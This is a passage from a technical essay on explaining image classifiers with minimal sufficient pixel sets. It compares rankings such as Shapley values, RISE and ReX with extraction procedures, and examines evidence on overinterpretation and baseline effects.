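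If the smallest possible tumour has a known size, an explanation of "no tumour" can also be a set of healthy pixels spaced too closely for a tumour to fit between them. For example, if every tumour covers a square of at least 10 by 10 pixels, healthy pixels where every tenth row crosses every tenth column are enough. On a scan of 120 by 120 pixels, that makes 144 pixels, or 1% of the image. This relies on tumours looking lighter than healthy tissue. Chockler and Halpern note that it wouldn't work for "no cat", because cats come in many colours. They have not implemented a general method.

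### Why exact answers are out of reach

Chockler and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a given set is a minimal sufficient set for one baseline. A yes-or-no problem is in co-NP if the right evidence makes a "no" easy to confirm. Here the evidence can be a smaller part of the set, and one query can confirm that it also keeps the label. "Complete" means the problem is at least as hard as any other in co-NP, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems.

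The proof translates a known hard problem, deciding whether a logical formula is unsatisfiable, into a question about pixels. A formula is unsatisfiable if no assignment of true or false to its variables makes it true. The proof uses a classifier with one pixel for each variable, visible if the variable is true and hidden if it is false. The classifier returns the label L when either the formula is true or all pixels are visible, but not both.

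If the formula is unsatisfiable, only the complete image gets L, so the set of all pixels is a minimal sufficient set. Conversely, suppose the set of all pixels is minimal and sufficient. The formula must be false for the complete image, because if it were true, both statements would hold and the classifier would not return L. It must also be false for every smaller set, because a smaller set that made it true would get L, and the full set would not be minimal. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable. This means any fast test for minimal sufficient sets would also be a fast test for unsatisfiable formulas.

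The formula "pixel 1 is visible and pixel 2 is hidden" is true when only pixel 1 is shown, so {1} gets L and the full set {1, 2} is not minimal.

A black-box observer who assumes nothing about the classifier can confirm that a set is minimal only by testing every smaller part of it, because any untested part might be sufficient. For a set of 500 pixels, that would take 2^500 − 1 queries. If the classifier is monotone, 501 queries are enough. Testing sufficiency alone always takes one query, so in practice ReX and similar programs guarantee that a set is sufficient but only approximate minimality.

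Kelly and Chockler extend the result to necessary and complete sets, and to sets that must pass with many fillings. In the last case, their proof that the problem is no harder than co-NP assumes a quick way to check whether a smaller set passes with all the fillings. Such a check exists for a short list of fillings, but not obviously for all possible ones. Finding the smallest abductive explanation is harder still. Ignatiev and colleagues place it in a class above both NP and co-NP, and their method may need exponentially many calls to the solver.

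### Guarantees or intuitive results?

Researchers who take a logical approach object that most explanation tools do not guarantee the quality of their explanations. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) treats only prime implicants as the explanations to aim for. On this view, a set of pixels that produces the label on a black background does not explain it if a different background would change the label. The ibex photograph supports this objection, because its sufficient sets contained no part of the animal.

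Chockler and colleagues reply that requiring a set of pixels to be sufficient whatever the other pixels contain gives much less intuitive results for images. They cite the results of *Anchors*, but this evidence is indirect, because an anchor has to preserve the model's answer for only 95% of fillings of a particular kind. In the *Anchors* user study, 26 participants predicted a model's answers more accurately with anchors than with LIME in most comparisons. This doesn't settle the matter either, because they worked with tables and questions about pictures, not image labels.

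The disagreement is clearer if we change the four-region example so that the classifier answers "dog" whenever region D contains a dog, and otherwise follows the usual rule. In the original image, D is empty lawn. If every filling counts, {C} is no longer sufficient, because D could be filled with a dog. The explanations become {C, D} and {A, B, D}. On the logical view, the lawn belongs in the explanation because the label depends on D containing no dog. But someone who asks why the classifier answered "ladybug" is unlikely to expect a piece of lawn in the explanation. In a real photograph, a competing object could appear almost anywhere, so such explanations would probably cover much of the picture.

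Kelly and Chockler try to reconcile the two sides by proving that causal explanations that hold in all possible contexts are equivalent to abductive explanations. Their program tests only masked copies with a single baseline, so the logical guarantee doesn't extend to its results. Ignatiev and colleagues have computed abductive explanations for neural networks, so Kelly and Chockler go too far when they write that such explanations can be computed effectively only for monotone or linear models. But computing them is still impractical for networks the size of ResNet50, which has about 25 million weights.

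Halpern's K is a better compromise because it makes the range of fillings an explicit choice. A few plain backgrounds may be enough for "ladybug", but for "no tumour", K has to include scans with tumours, since the explanation is meant to rule tumours out.

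## Why a ranking does not determine a sufficient set

A program that has ranked the regions of an image could try to build a sufficient set by taking regions from the top. How well this works depends on what the scores reveal about combinations of regions. In the four-region example, the classifier keeps the label when C is visible or A and B are both visible. The main scoring methods give these results:

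| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Linear fit without weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Responsibility (visible regions) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Four of the five methods rank C first, and C alone keeps the label. But no row shows that A and B together would also keep it.

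Some of these numbers also fit a different classifier. Suppose the label survives only when C is visible together with A or B. The minimal sufficient sets are then {A, C} and {B, C} instead of {C} and {A, B}, but the linear fit and the Shapley values are the same as in the table. RISE gives lower scores (0.5 for A and B, 0.75 for C, 0.375 for D), but only because the average class score falls from 0.625 to 0.375. Min–max scaling turns both sets of RISE scores into the same heat map. These methods measure how often a region makes a difference, and C does so equally often whether it can replace A and B or needs one of them.

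Responsibility does separate these two classifiers, because C's value falls from 1 to 1/2. It fails on another pair.

### Two classifiers with the same scores

Suppose classifier 1 keeps the label when regions A and B are both visible, or when C and D are. Classifier 2 keeps it when A and C are both visible, or when B and D are. Suppose also that a scoring method treats regions alike, meaning that each region keeps its score when the regions are renamed.

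Swapping the names A and B leaves classifier 1's rule unchanged, so A and B must have the same score. The same argument applies to C and D. Swapping A with C and B with D also leaves the rule unchanged, so A and C must have the same score. All four regions therefore have the same score.

Swapping the names B and C turns classifier 1 into classifier 2. Each method gives the four regions equal scores, so its map is the same for both classifiers. Every region scores 0 with the sliding window, 0.625 with RISE, 0.375 with the linear fit, 0.25 with Shapley values and 0.5 with responsibility.

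The explanations differ, however. {A, B} is sufficient only for classifier 1 and {A, C} only for classifier 2, while {A, D} is sufficient for neither. A procedure that uses only the scores therefore cannot return a minimal sufficient set for both classifiers. Any pair it chooses will be wrong for at least one of them, and any three regions would be sufficient for both but not minimal for either.

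The same problem can occur without a tie. Suppose each classifier's class score is 0.8 if its rule is satisfied and 0 otherwise, plus 0.04 if A is visible, 0.03 for B, 0.02 for C and 0.01 for D, and that the label requires a score above 0.5. The Shapley values of A, B, C and D are then 0.24, 0.23, 0.22 and 0.21 for both classifiers, so both have the same strict ranking. When only A and B are visible, the class score is 0.87 for classifier 1 and 0.07 for classifier 2, so the top two regions are sufficient for the label only in classifier 1.

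Counting leads to a similar conclusion for rankings, without any assumption about the method. Four regions have 75 possible rankings, including those with ties, but monotone classifiers can have 166 different collections of sufficient sets, excluding the two trivial cases in which the label always or never survives. Some of these collections must therefore share a ranking. With six regions, there are 4,683 rankings and more than 7.8 million collections.

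### No place to stop

A prefix of a ranking is the set of its first k regions or pixels, for some k. The ranking doesn't show which prefix is the shortest sufficient one. In the opening example, a program that takes regions in the order C, A, B, D should stop after one region. For the other classifier with the same Shapley values, it should stop after two.

Classifiers with the same Shapley values can need very different amounts of the image to keep the label. If a classifier keeps the label exactly when at least k of the four regions are visible, every region has a Shapley value of 1/4 for any k from 1 to 4. A quarter of the image is enough when k is 1, but the whole image is needed when k is 4. The original RISE score of every region would be 1 in the first case and 0.125 in the second, but the drawn map would be flat in both.

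### Joint effects

Because all four regions tie for classifier 1, a sorting program may put them in any order. Suppose it produces A, C, B, D. The prefix {A, C} fails and {A, C, B} succeeds, so the program returns three regions, although A and B would be enough, because it added C before B. If the program breaks ties at random, it returns three regions in two thirds of cases. With ten such pairs instead of two, an unlucky order would list one region from every pair first, and the program would return 11 regions.

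In *Soft Local Completeness*, Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues approach joint effects through sums of scores. They point out that local accuracy is a weak requirement, because even a flat map's scores can be rescaled to add up correctly for the full image. They would like the scores of the visible pixels to add up correctly for every masked copy, but acknowledge that this is often impossible. With Classifier 1, for example, neither A nor B alone keeps the label, so each would need a score of 0, but together they would need a total of 1. Their method therefore minimises the squared errors over many random masks. This is another linear fit and, apart from the effect of a term that smooths the map, it also gives the four regions equal scores.

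A ranking built step by step can do better, because the program tests each candidate region together with the regions already visible. A greedy search might pick A arbitrarily, but it would then reveal B next for classifier 1 and C next for classifier 2. In *Less is More*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) build their ranking this way and intend its prefixes to serve as explanations of different sizes. They explicitly allow for regions that duplicate, complement or interfere with one another. However, a region's position depends on earlier choices, so B's second place shows that B is useful after A, not that B matters more than C or D in general.

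### Alternatives

Even a well-built ranking gives only one sequence of prefixes, so it can miss other sets that are sufficient for the label. In the four-region example, a ranking that starts with C has no prefix that contains A and B without C, so the second explanation never appears.

Shitole and colleagues found this problem in a photograph of a goldfinch. The VGG network confidently classified each of three different parts of the picture as a goldfinch, although two heat maps gave little indication of these alternatives. To see how common such alternatives are, they used their 90% rule and grid of patches to count minimal sufficient sets in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Their widest search found an average of 1.87 sets per photograph when the sets could not share any patch, and 4.51 when two sets could share one.

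These averages may be unreliable. In another table in the same paper, 79% of photographs had only one set when no sharing was allowed, and 15% had two. That would give an average of about 1.2, so the two tables cannot both describe the same count. The counts may also be too low, because the search keeps only a limited number of candidates at each step and can miss sets.

Shitole and colleagues display the alternative sufficient sets in a structured attention graph. The top level contains up to three minimal sufficient sets, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Each level below shows the sets left after removing one more patch, with their class scores, until the score falls below 40%. A reader can see both the alternatives and how much each patch matters within them.

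In a user study, 60 students looked at ten photographs, each with two partly hidden versions, and predicted which version would get the higher class score. Those who had the graph answered 8.6 of the ten questions correctly on average, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for two kinds of heat map. Guessing would give 5. The test favours the graph, because the graph displays scores for partly hidden images, which the questions are about. Clicking on an answer also highlighted the matching parts of the graph. A further group without this feature did worse, but still significantly better than the heat-map groups. The study therefore supports the limited claim that the heat maps hardly helped people predict how the classifier responds to combinations of regions. Readers needed more time to understand the graphs than the heat maps.

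The number of alternatives depends on the network. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) ran a similar search on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a blurred baseline. They also removed patches from each minimal set one at a time and counted the smaller sets that still produced at least half of the original class score.

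| Network | Minimal sets per image | Patches per set | Smaller sets with at least half the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (convolutional) | 6.93 | 7.17 | 330 |
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T (newer convolutional) | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

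All of these networks have several alternative sufficient sets per image on average. They differ more in how their scores change when part of a set is missing. Jiang and colleagues call a network compositional if its score declines gradually as patches are removed, as it does for most of the transformers. They call a network disjunctive if it needs only a few patches, can use any of several combinations, and loses much of its confidence when one patch of a combination is missing.

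The cause seems to be normalisation more than the choice between convolutions and transformers. Normalisation is a part of training that keeps a network's inner values within a stable range. When the researchers replaced another common form of it with batch normalisation, the last count fell from 3,090 to 673 in a version of ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in a version of Swin. Changing the baseline from a blur to a grey fill also lowered Swin-T's count, from 7,268 to 1,374, still far above ResNet50's 234.

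A ranking probably loses less information about a compositional network, because contributions that build up gradually are closer to a sum. A list of single scores is least adequate for a disjunctive network, because its rule resembles the "A and B, or C and D" of classifier 1.

### When more pixels lose the label

Adding pixels to a sufficient set can change a real classifier's label, so a program that takes too many regions may not even end up with a sufficient set. Kelly and Chockler give the example of a photograph that ResNet50 labels "ladybug" with a score of 0.46. A small set of its pixels is sufficient for that label, but adding a few more of its pixels changes the label to "eft", a young newt. The number of added pixels is 10 in the figure caption and 20 in the main text, but either is less than 0.05% of an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

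The ladybug example shows that adding a margin around the hottest area of a heat map, which a reader might do to be safe, can make a sufficient set insufficient. As pixels are added in rank order, the set can become sufficient, then insufficient, then sufficient again. The top 4% of pixels may therefore fail the test even if the top 3% pass.

Extra pixels can lower the class score without changing the label. Jiang and colleagues found cases in which a few patches scored higher for a class than the full image did. Shitole and colleagues nevertheless call it reasonable to assume that a classifier is monotone when they interpret their graphs as logical rules. Chen and colleagues instead allow a region to count against the label. They also criticise the earlier search for relying only on changes in class score, which they consider often unstable.

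### Attribution and logical relevance

Some researchers in the logic-based tradition have a more basic objection, that attribution scores based on Shapley values can be wrong about which features matter at all. This tradition requires an explanation to guarantee the label whatever values the other features take. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal explanation of this kind, and irrelevant otherwise. They then compare relevance with exact Shapley values, calculated by averaging over all values of the hidden features instead of using a baseline.

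In one example, a classifier takes four features, each 0 or 1. It returns 1 when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. For an input of four zeros, it returns 0. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at zero guarantees this answer, and no other minimal set does, so feature 1 is irrelevant. But feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.17, while the three relevant features have −0.12 each, so a ranking by absolute value puts the irrelevant feature first.

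Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features on all 16 inputs. The middle column below gives their percentages, and the last column gives their counts of conflicts divided by the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input.

| Conflict | Functions with at least one case | Share of all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a score other than 0 | 99.67% | 75% |
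| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% | 0.2% |

The more serious conflicts are therefore much rarer for a single prediction than the percentages of functions suggest. But they also occur in larger examples, since *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of variables.

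The revised article, *Explainability is Not a Game*, in *Communications of the ACM*, gives a more vivid example. A college uses a decision tree to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The tree always predicts 1 for honours students. For other students, the prediction depends on where they live and what they study. For an honours student who studies science and lives in a city, only honours status matters for the prediction, yet its Shapley value is 0, while her field of study scores −0.5 and her urban home 0.08. A second tree differs only in two numbers that apply to arts students without honours. With that tree, her honours status scores 0.28 and ranks first, although the tree still predicts 1 for every honours student.

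The zero results from increases and decreases that cancel when averaged over all orders in which the facts could be learned. If nothing else is known about the student, learning that she has honours lowers the expected number of activities from 1.42 to 1. If her field is already known to be science, the same fact raises the expected number from 0.5 to 1.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the objection that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things and so need not agree. It argues that if a feature of the highest importance for a prediction can score 0, the score will mislead people whatever meaning it is given. It also cites an earlier claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

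Shapley scores are meaningful, though the critics are right that people misdescribe them. In the small example, feature 1 affects the average prediction when the other features are unknown, so it has influence in Shapley's sense, but it has no effect once the other three are fixed at their actual values. Its score correctly measures how much the feature shifted the expected prediction on average, but it is misleading to read the score as showing whether the prediction depended on that feature.

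Critics of Shapley values have since moved towards repairing them. *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that the negative results are no reason to abandon Shapley values, and proposes a new definition of the scores. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, set out this correction. They replace the expected prediction with

v(S) = 1 if S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise,

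and compute ordinary Shapley values from v. Fixing more features can never remove a guarantee, so no contribution is negative and none can cancel out. A feature then scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

The Shapley values in the opening table also behave this way, though they use one baseline instead of all possible values. Because the classifier in that example is monotone and outputs only 1 or 0, D scores 0 and every region in a minimal sufficient set scores above 0. With non-monotone classifiers, positive and negative contributions can again cancel.

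Létoffé and colleagues also compared the usual SHAP tool with nuSHAP, which estimates the corrected scores. On 20 images of handwritten digits, the average agreement between the tools' top five features, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0 to one decimal place. The average reached 0.84 and 0.7 on two small tables of data, so their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the tools is too sweeping. The result for digits is also hard to interpret. Images have many nearly interchangeable pixels, so two top-five lists can easily differ. And in nuSHAP, a set of pixels counts as sufficient if no sampled input that matches the image on those pixels has a different label. With hundreds of pixels, few samples may match, so a set can pass just because no counterexample was sampled.

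The correction solves the problem of irrelevant features, but the corrected scores still don't determine a sufficient set. They are 0.25 for every region of both classifier 1 and classifier 2.

### What a ranking is good for

A region's average contribution can be useful to know. Suppose that dirt on a camera lens hides each region of the four-region image with probability 1/2, and someone can keep one region clean. Keeping C clean raises the probability that the classifier keeps the label from 0.625 to 1, while keeping A clean raises it only to 0.75. RISE scores show directly how much each choice helps, whereas a list of minimal sufficient sets doesn't contain these probabilities.

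A ranking can also guide a search for a sufficient set, if the program tests the candidates on the classifier. Kelly and Chockler used rankings from three tools to decide which pixels to add first. All three led to sufficient sets, but a poor ranking made the program collect many unnecessary pixels first. LIME's ranking led to sets that averaged 14% of the image, compared with 4% for ReX's. With Grad-CAM, the average was about 5% on ResNet50 but 61% on a Swin transformer.

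## Extracting a sufficient set from a ranking

Programs that extract sufficient sets differ in how many queries they need and in whether the result can still contain superfluous pixels.

### Adding pixels from the top

ReX, by Chockler and colleagues, uses the simplest procedure. It starts from the fully masked image, reveals pixels one at a time from the highest-ranked down, queries the classifier after each, and stops as soon as the original label returns. The result is the shortest sufficient prefix of the ranking. The final query confirms that the prefix is sufficient, but only its last pixel is certain to be needed, because the previous prefix did not restore the label. In the four-region example, the order A, C, B, D yields A and C, although C alone is enough.

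The procedure makes one query per pixel in the set. On a 224 by 224 image, a set that covers 3.3% of the pixels takes about 1,700 queries, and one that covers two thirds takes about 33,500. A poor ranking therefore makes the set larger and the extraction slower. Extraction added about 2 seconds to the 4 seconds ReX needed for its map, and about 4 seconds to Grad-CAM, whose map is noisier but takes almost no time. Revealing 50 pixels at a time would reduce 1,700 queries to 34, and would usually add at most 49 extra pixels to the set.

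Binary search needs even fewer queries, about 16. The program tests the prefix that contains half of the pixels, then continues with shorter prefixes if it keeps the label and longer ones if not. This is guaranteed to find the shortest sufficient prefix only if every longer prefix is also sufficient. That condition can fail, as when Kelly and Chockler changed the label from ladybug to newt by adding a few pixels. Suppose that the prefixes of 1,000 to 1,010 pixels keep the label, those of 1,011 to 20,000 lose it, and all longer ones keep it. Binary search tests 25,088 pixels, which keep the label, then 12,544, which lose it, and ends at 20,001, a sufficient set 20 times as large as necessary.

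### Removing the least useful pixel

Carter and colleagues start from the complete image instead. At each step, their program temporarily hides each remaining pixel in turn, then permanently hides the one whose loss leaves the highest class score. It continues until every pixel is hidden. The sufficient set is the last ℓ pixels it hid, where ℓ is just large enough for the class score to reach the threshold τ.

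Removing any single pixel from this set lowers the score below τ. When only these ℓ pixels were left, the program tried hiding each one and chose the removal that left the highest score. That score was below τ, since otherwise ℓ would have been smaller, so every other removal also gave a score below τ.

This procedure takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 queries for n pixels, which is 524,800 for a 32 × 32 image and about 1.26 billion for a 224 × 224 one. For large photographs, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses gradients. One backward pass estimates the effect of hiding each pixel, and the program hides k pixels at once, so it needs only about n/k passes. The sets are still sufficient but may be larger, and the method is no longer black-box.

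How the program breaks ties can determine the result. In the four-region example, hiding any one region leaves the label unchanged, so the first step is a four-way tie. The program ends with A and B if it hides C, and with C if it hides A or B. For one real network, Carter and colleagues traced a concentration of selected pixels along the bottom edge of the images to the way their program broke ties.

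### Delta debugging

Software engineers use delta debugging to shorten an input that makes a program fail, while checking that the program still fails. For images, the label takes the place of the failure:

1. Split the current set into two groups.
2. Try hiding each group. If the label stays, discard that group and return to step 1 with the rest.
3. If no group can go, split the set into twice as many groups and repeat step 2.
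4. Stop when every group is a single element and none can go.

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight elements, of which only 2 and 4 are needed. The program discards elements 5 to 8 with one query. It cannot discard either half of the remaining four, so it tests single elements and discards 1. After another failed split, it discards 3.

The number of queries is on the order of n log n in favourable cases and n² in the worst case. As with backward selection, the result is guaranteed to contain no single element that can be removed, but it may not be minimal if the classifier is not monotone. The result also depends on how the elements are grouped. In the four-region example, a program that first tries hiding A and B ends with C, while one that first tries hiding C and D ends with A and B. A ranking can help because the program can use it to group the lowest-ranked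 pixels and try discarding those groups first.

Khadka and colleagues apply the procedure to units inside the network instead of pixels, so their method is white-box. For networks in which the units' contributions add up, they test each unit only once and state that the guarantee still holds, but it can fail. Suppose three units contribute +2, +3 and −4 to the label's lead over its only rival, so the lead is 1. Hiding either positive unit changes the label, so the program keeps both. It then discards the negative unit, which raises the lead to 5. Either positive unit would now be enough alone, but the program doesn't test them again.

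### Building the order by testing its prefixes

LiMA, the greedy search of Chen and colleagues, orders the regions itself instead of starting from a finished ranking. A plain greedy search, which tries every remaining region at each step, takes n(n + 1)/2 evaluations to order n regions, or 1,225 for 49 regions. LiMA takes 805 because it fills the order from both ends. Each sweep over the remaining regions also shows which ones help least, and LiMA tests up to eight of these for the last free place. The number of evaluations still grows with the square of the number of regions.

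One evaluation can take more than one query. LiMA's objective combines four quantities, and the two with the largest weights require the network's features for two images, one showing only the candidate set and one hiding only that set. For 49 regions, the total is at most 1,660 queries, compared with 2,500 for the plain search. An online service that returns only labels and class scores doesn't supply these features, so an outside observer would need a different objective.

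LiMA has no guarantee that its choices are close to the best possible. Greedy search has such guarantees for certain objectives with diminishing returns, where a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. The four-region example violates this condition, because A adds nothing to an empty set but restores the label once B is visible. LiMA also returns an order rather than a set, so the user still has to query its prefixes.

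| Procedure | Queries for n elements | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Adding in ranked order | At most n | Sufficient, and the shortest such prefix |
| Binary search over prefixes | About log₂ n | Sufficient, but perhaps not the shortest such prefix |
| Backward selection | n(n + 1)/2 | Reaches the threshold, and no single element can go |
| Delta debugging | n log n to n² | Sufficient, and no single element can go |
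| LiMA | Of the order of n² | None until the user tests the prefixes |

### The same extraction for every tool

Adding pixels from the top works with any ranking, so it can also be used to compare rankings. Chockler and colleagues did this in their June 2026 article for ReX and eight other tools, using three networks and four image collections. The table shows the average share of an ImageNet photograph that the classifier needed to recover the original label.

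| Ranking from | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt-Large | ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 43.6% | 54.8% |

ReX had the smallest average in all twelve combinations of network and collection. But ReX's developers ran the comparison, and they used every tool's default settings, which may suit some tools better than others. The test also favors ReX because ReX ranks pixels by whether the label survives, while RISE and LIME rank them by average effects on the class score. Individual results varied a lot around the averages. For ReX on ResNet50, the standard deviation was 3.5% of the image, slightly more than the mean.

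The KernelSHAP row needs more caution. Chockler and colleagues suggest that the method is not a natural fit for explaining images. They ran it from Captum, a software library of explanation tools. Captum's version uses 25 masked copies by default and does not divide the image into regions, according to its *kernel shap* page and source code. Each number in the input then counts as a separate feature, according to Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* page, which describes a related method. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such numbers, and 25 masked copies cannot determine that many coefficients, or even the coefficients for 60 regions. DEEL-AI's *Kernel Shap*, from another library, uses 800 copies by default and lets the user group pixels into regions.

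KernelSHAP's ranking appears to have been close to random. Chockler and colleagues also averaged the class score, as a fraction of the original score, while adding pixels in ranked order and while removing them in that order. With a random order, the two averages should be equal, because a random 30% of the pixels is equally informative whether the program reached it by adding or by removing. For KernelSHAP on ResNet50, the averages were 0.25 for adding and 0.26 for removing, and on the vision transformer both were 0.35. For ReX on ResNet50, they were 1.11 for adding and 0.34 for removing. The 66.9% is therefore better treated as a control than as an evaluation of Shapley values. It shows roughly how much of a photograph ResNet50 needs when pixels are added in an arbitrary order.

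### The label returns before the score does

Extraction stops at the first prefix that gets the same label as the whole image, however low its score. The washbasin's sufficient set scored only 0.04, against 0.60 for the whole image. The drop was smaller for a photograph that the network MobileNet mistook for an ox, from 0.29 to 0.18.

The simplest repair is to keep adding pixels until the score reaches a chosen fraction of the original score. Kelly and Chockler's program also checks necessity. It reveals pixels in ranked order in one image and hides the same pixels in a copy of the photograph. It stops when the classifier gives the first image the label with a high enough score and no longer gives the second that label. A further stage tries to reproduce the original score by adding pixels with high responsibility if the score is too low, and pixels with little or no responsibility if it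 is too high.

Reproducing the original score took 53% of the image on average with ReX's ranking, 54% with LIME's and 59% with Grad-CAM's. Many of these pixels only adjust the score, as they did for the washbasin. The score can also jump past the target between one pixel and the next, and the search then continues. The three percentages are close even though the rankings differ greatly in how soon they restore the label, so requiring an exact match probably affects the result more than the ranking does.

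A high score alone requires far less of the image. Carter and colleagues used their gradient-based search and found that the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of an ImageNet photograph to reach a score of 0.9.

### Fifteen networks

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) used ReX to compare sufficient sets across 15 networks, three from each of five families. They ran every network on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with the same random seed.

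| Family | Average share of the image |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5.0% to 8.1% |
| EVA (large vision transformers) | 5.4% to 7.0% |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 9.9% to 15.6% |
| ResNet152 | 13.4% to 14.4% |
| Inception | 23.0% to 25.0% |

The sets also lay in different places. For photographs that the best network of each family classified correctly, the average Dice coefficient between two networks' sets ranged from 0.14, for EVA Giant and Inception, to 0.30, for ConvNeXt and ViT Large. Differences in size explain part of the low overlap. Sets that cover 5.4% and 23% of an image, the averages for EVA Giant and Inception V4, cannot have a Dice coefficient above 0.38. But two sets of these sizes placed at random would have a coefficient of about 0.09, so the measured 0.14 is not much higher than chance.

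Kelly and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to need fewer pixels, and suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting. However, the model family alone doesn't determine the size of the set. In the 2026 comparison, the same tool needed 3.3% of the image for ResNet50 and 16.9% for a vision transformer, whereas in Kelly and colleagues' study it needed about 14% for ResNet152 and 9.9% for the most accurate ViT. How a network is trained and how it prepares its input may matter as much as its architecture.

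Sets for wrong answers were larger than those for correct ones, by 2.6% of the image after adjustment for differences between the networks. Kelly and colleagues propose using set size to check individual decisions. But Carter and colleagues, using small photographs and a fixed score threshold, found that sets for misclassified images were consistently smaller, even though the networks were less confident about these images. Anyone using set size as a warning sign would have to calibrate it for the particular classifier and extraction method.

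### Retraining on a twentieth of the pixels

Carter and colleagues coined the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a label in pixels that mean nothing to people. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They ranked the pixels of each image by backward selection, kept the top 5%, or about 51 pixels, and set the rest to zero, the average colour.

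| Images shown to ResNet18 | Trained on full images | Trained on images of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Top 5% of pixels | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% | 51.3% |

The network was as accurate on 51 selected pixels as on the full image. New networks trained only on reduced images reached the same accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. On ImageNet, a new Inception v3 trained on 10% of each image's pixels classified 71.4% of the reduced test images correctly, compared with 77.4% for the original network on full images. Four people shown CIFAR-10 images with 5% of the pixels recognised only 19.2% of them, where guessing would give 10%.

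Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns that a network can learn and apply to new images from the same collection. The retraining is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the selection procedure kept pixels that supported the original network's predicted label in every image, including the test images. The positions of those pixels can therefore reveal the label, regardless of the pixels' values. Identifying one of ten classes takes only 3.3 bits, while a choice of 51 positions out of 1,024 can carry more than 280. A new network could learn to infer the original network's label from the positions alone, and its accuracy would then be close to the original network's, as it was in the experiment.

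The random pixels don't have this problem, because their positions are independent of the label. Networks trained on them were right about half the time, five times as often as by guessing. A twentieth of a small photograph therefore contains usable evidence, but the experiment cannot show how much of the rise from there to 95% comes from better pixels and how much from the pattern of the selected positions.

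### Real cues or products of the baseline?

A very small sufficient set may mean that the classifier uses such small cues in complete photographs, or that they work only because the rest of the image is a flat colour. Kelly and colleagues point out that nearly all of ReX's masked copies are unlike anything in the training data, so a small set may also mean that the network is robust to masking.

The strongest evidence for the influence of the baseline is the ibex photograph, whose sufficient sets contained no part of the animal. Missingness bias makes such results possible, and the search makes them more likely. Backward selection tries about half a million masked copies of a CIFAR-10 image and keeps the highest-scoring copy at each step, so it can find combinations of pixels that happen to score well on one network. The sets were specific to the network. One ResNet18 correctly classified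 94.8% of the images reduced to its own top 5% of pixels, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8% of them.

This doesn't prove that the cues are artefacts, since two networks can learn different but equally valid cues. Carter and colleagues take this view, and found that groups of networks that vote together need larger sets than the individual networks do. Some of their ImageNet sets also contain plausible shortcuts, such as bamboo for "giant panda" and the plate and table for "pizza". Even so, the search method affects where the pixels lie. The gradient-based search also tended to select pixels at the edges of CIFAR-10 images, while the exhaustive search found other, equally sufficient sets.

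If the baseline alone produced the label, there would be no reason to expect the selected pixels to lie on the object. In a collection of images with hand-drawn object outlines, 62% of the pixels in ReX's sets for ResNet50 lay inside the outline, compared with 24% for KernelSHAP's nearly random order.

The most direct test is to change what surrounds the pixels. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) search for sufficient pixels with a method that needs gradients, filling the rest of the image with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted one. They then keep the top 10% of the pixels and replace the others with a filling the search did not use, made of values estimated from the surrounding pixels plus noise. The average class score was still 0.74 for one vision transformer and 0.76 for another, which flat colour cannot explain.

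Trędowicz and colleagues also repeated the search with five random seeds. The masks for one network had an average correlation of 0.84 across seeds, while those for a transformer and a convolutional network had a correlation of 0.27. The differences between networks are therefore mostly not noise from the search.

Together, the results make it likely that many networks can recognise a photograph from about a tenth of its pixels. They give much less support to sets of 1% or 3% of the pixels that barely produce the label on a single flat colour. To test a set that small, an observer can query the classifier with it on several fills, and with random sets of the same size on the same fills. If the random sets also produce the label, the fill is probably responsible. With four fills and 20 random sets, this takes 84 queries, far fewer than the extraction.

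## Testing whether a heat map is right

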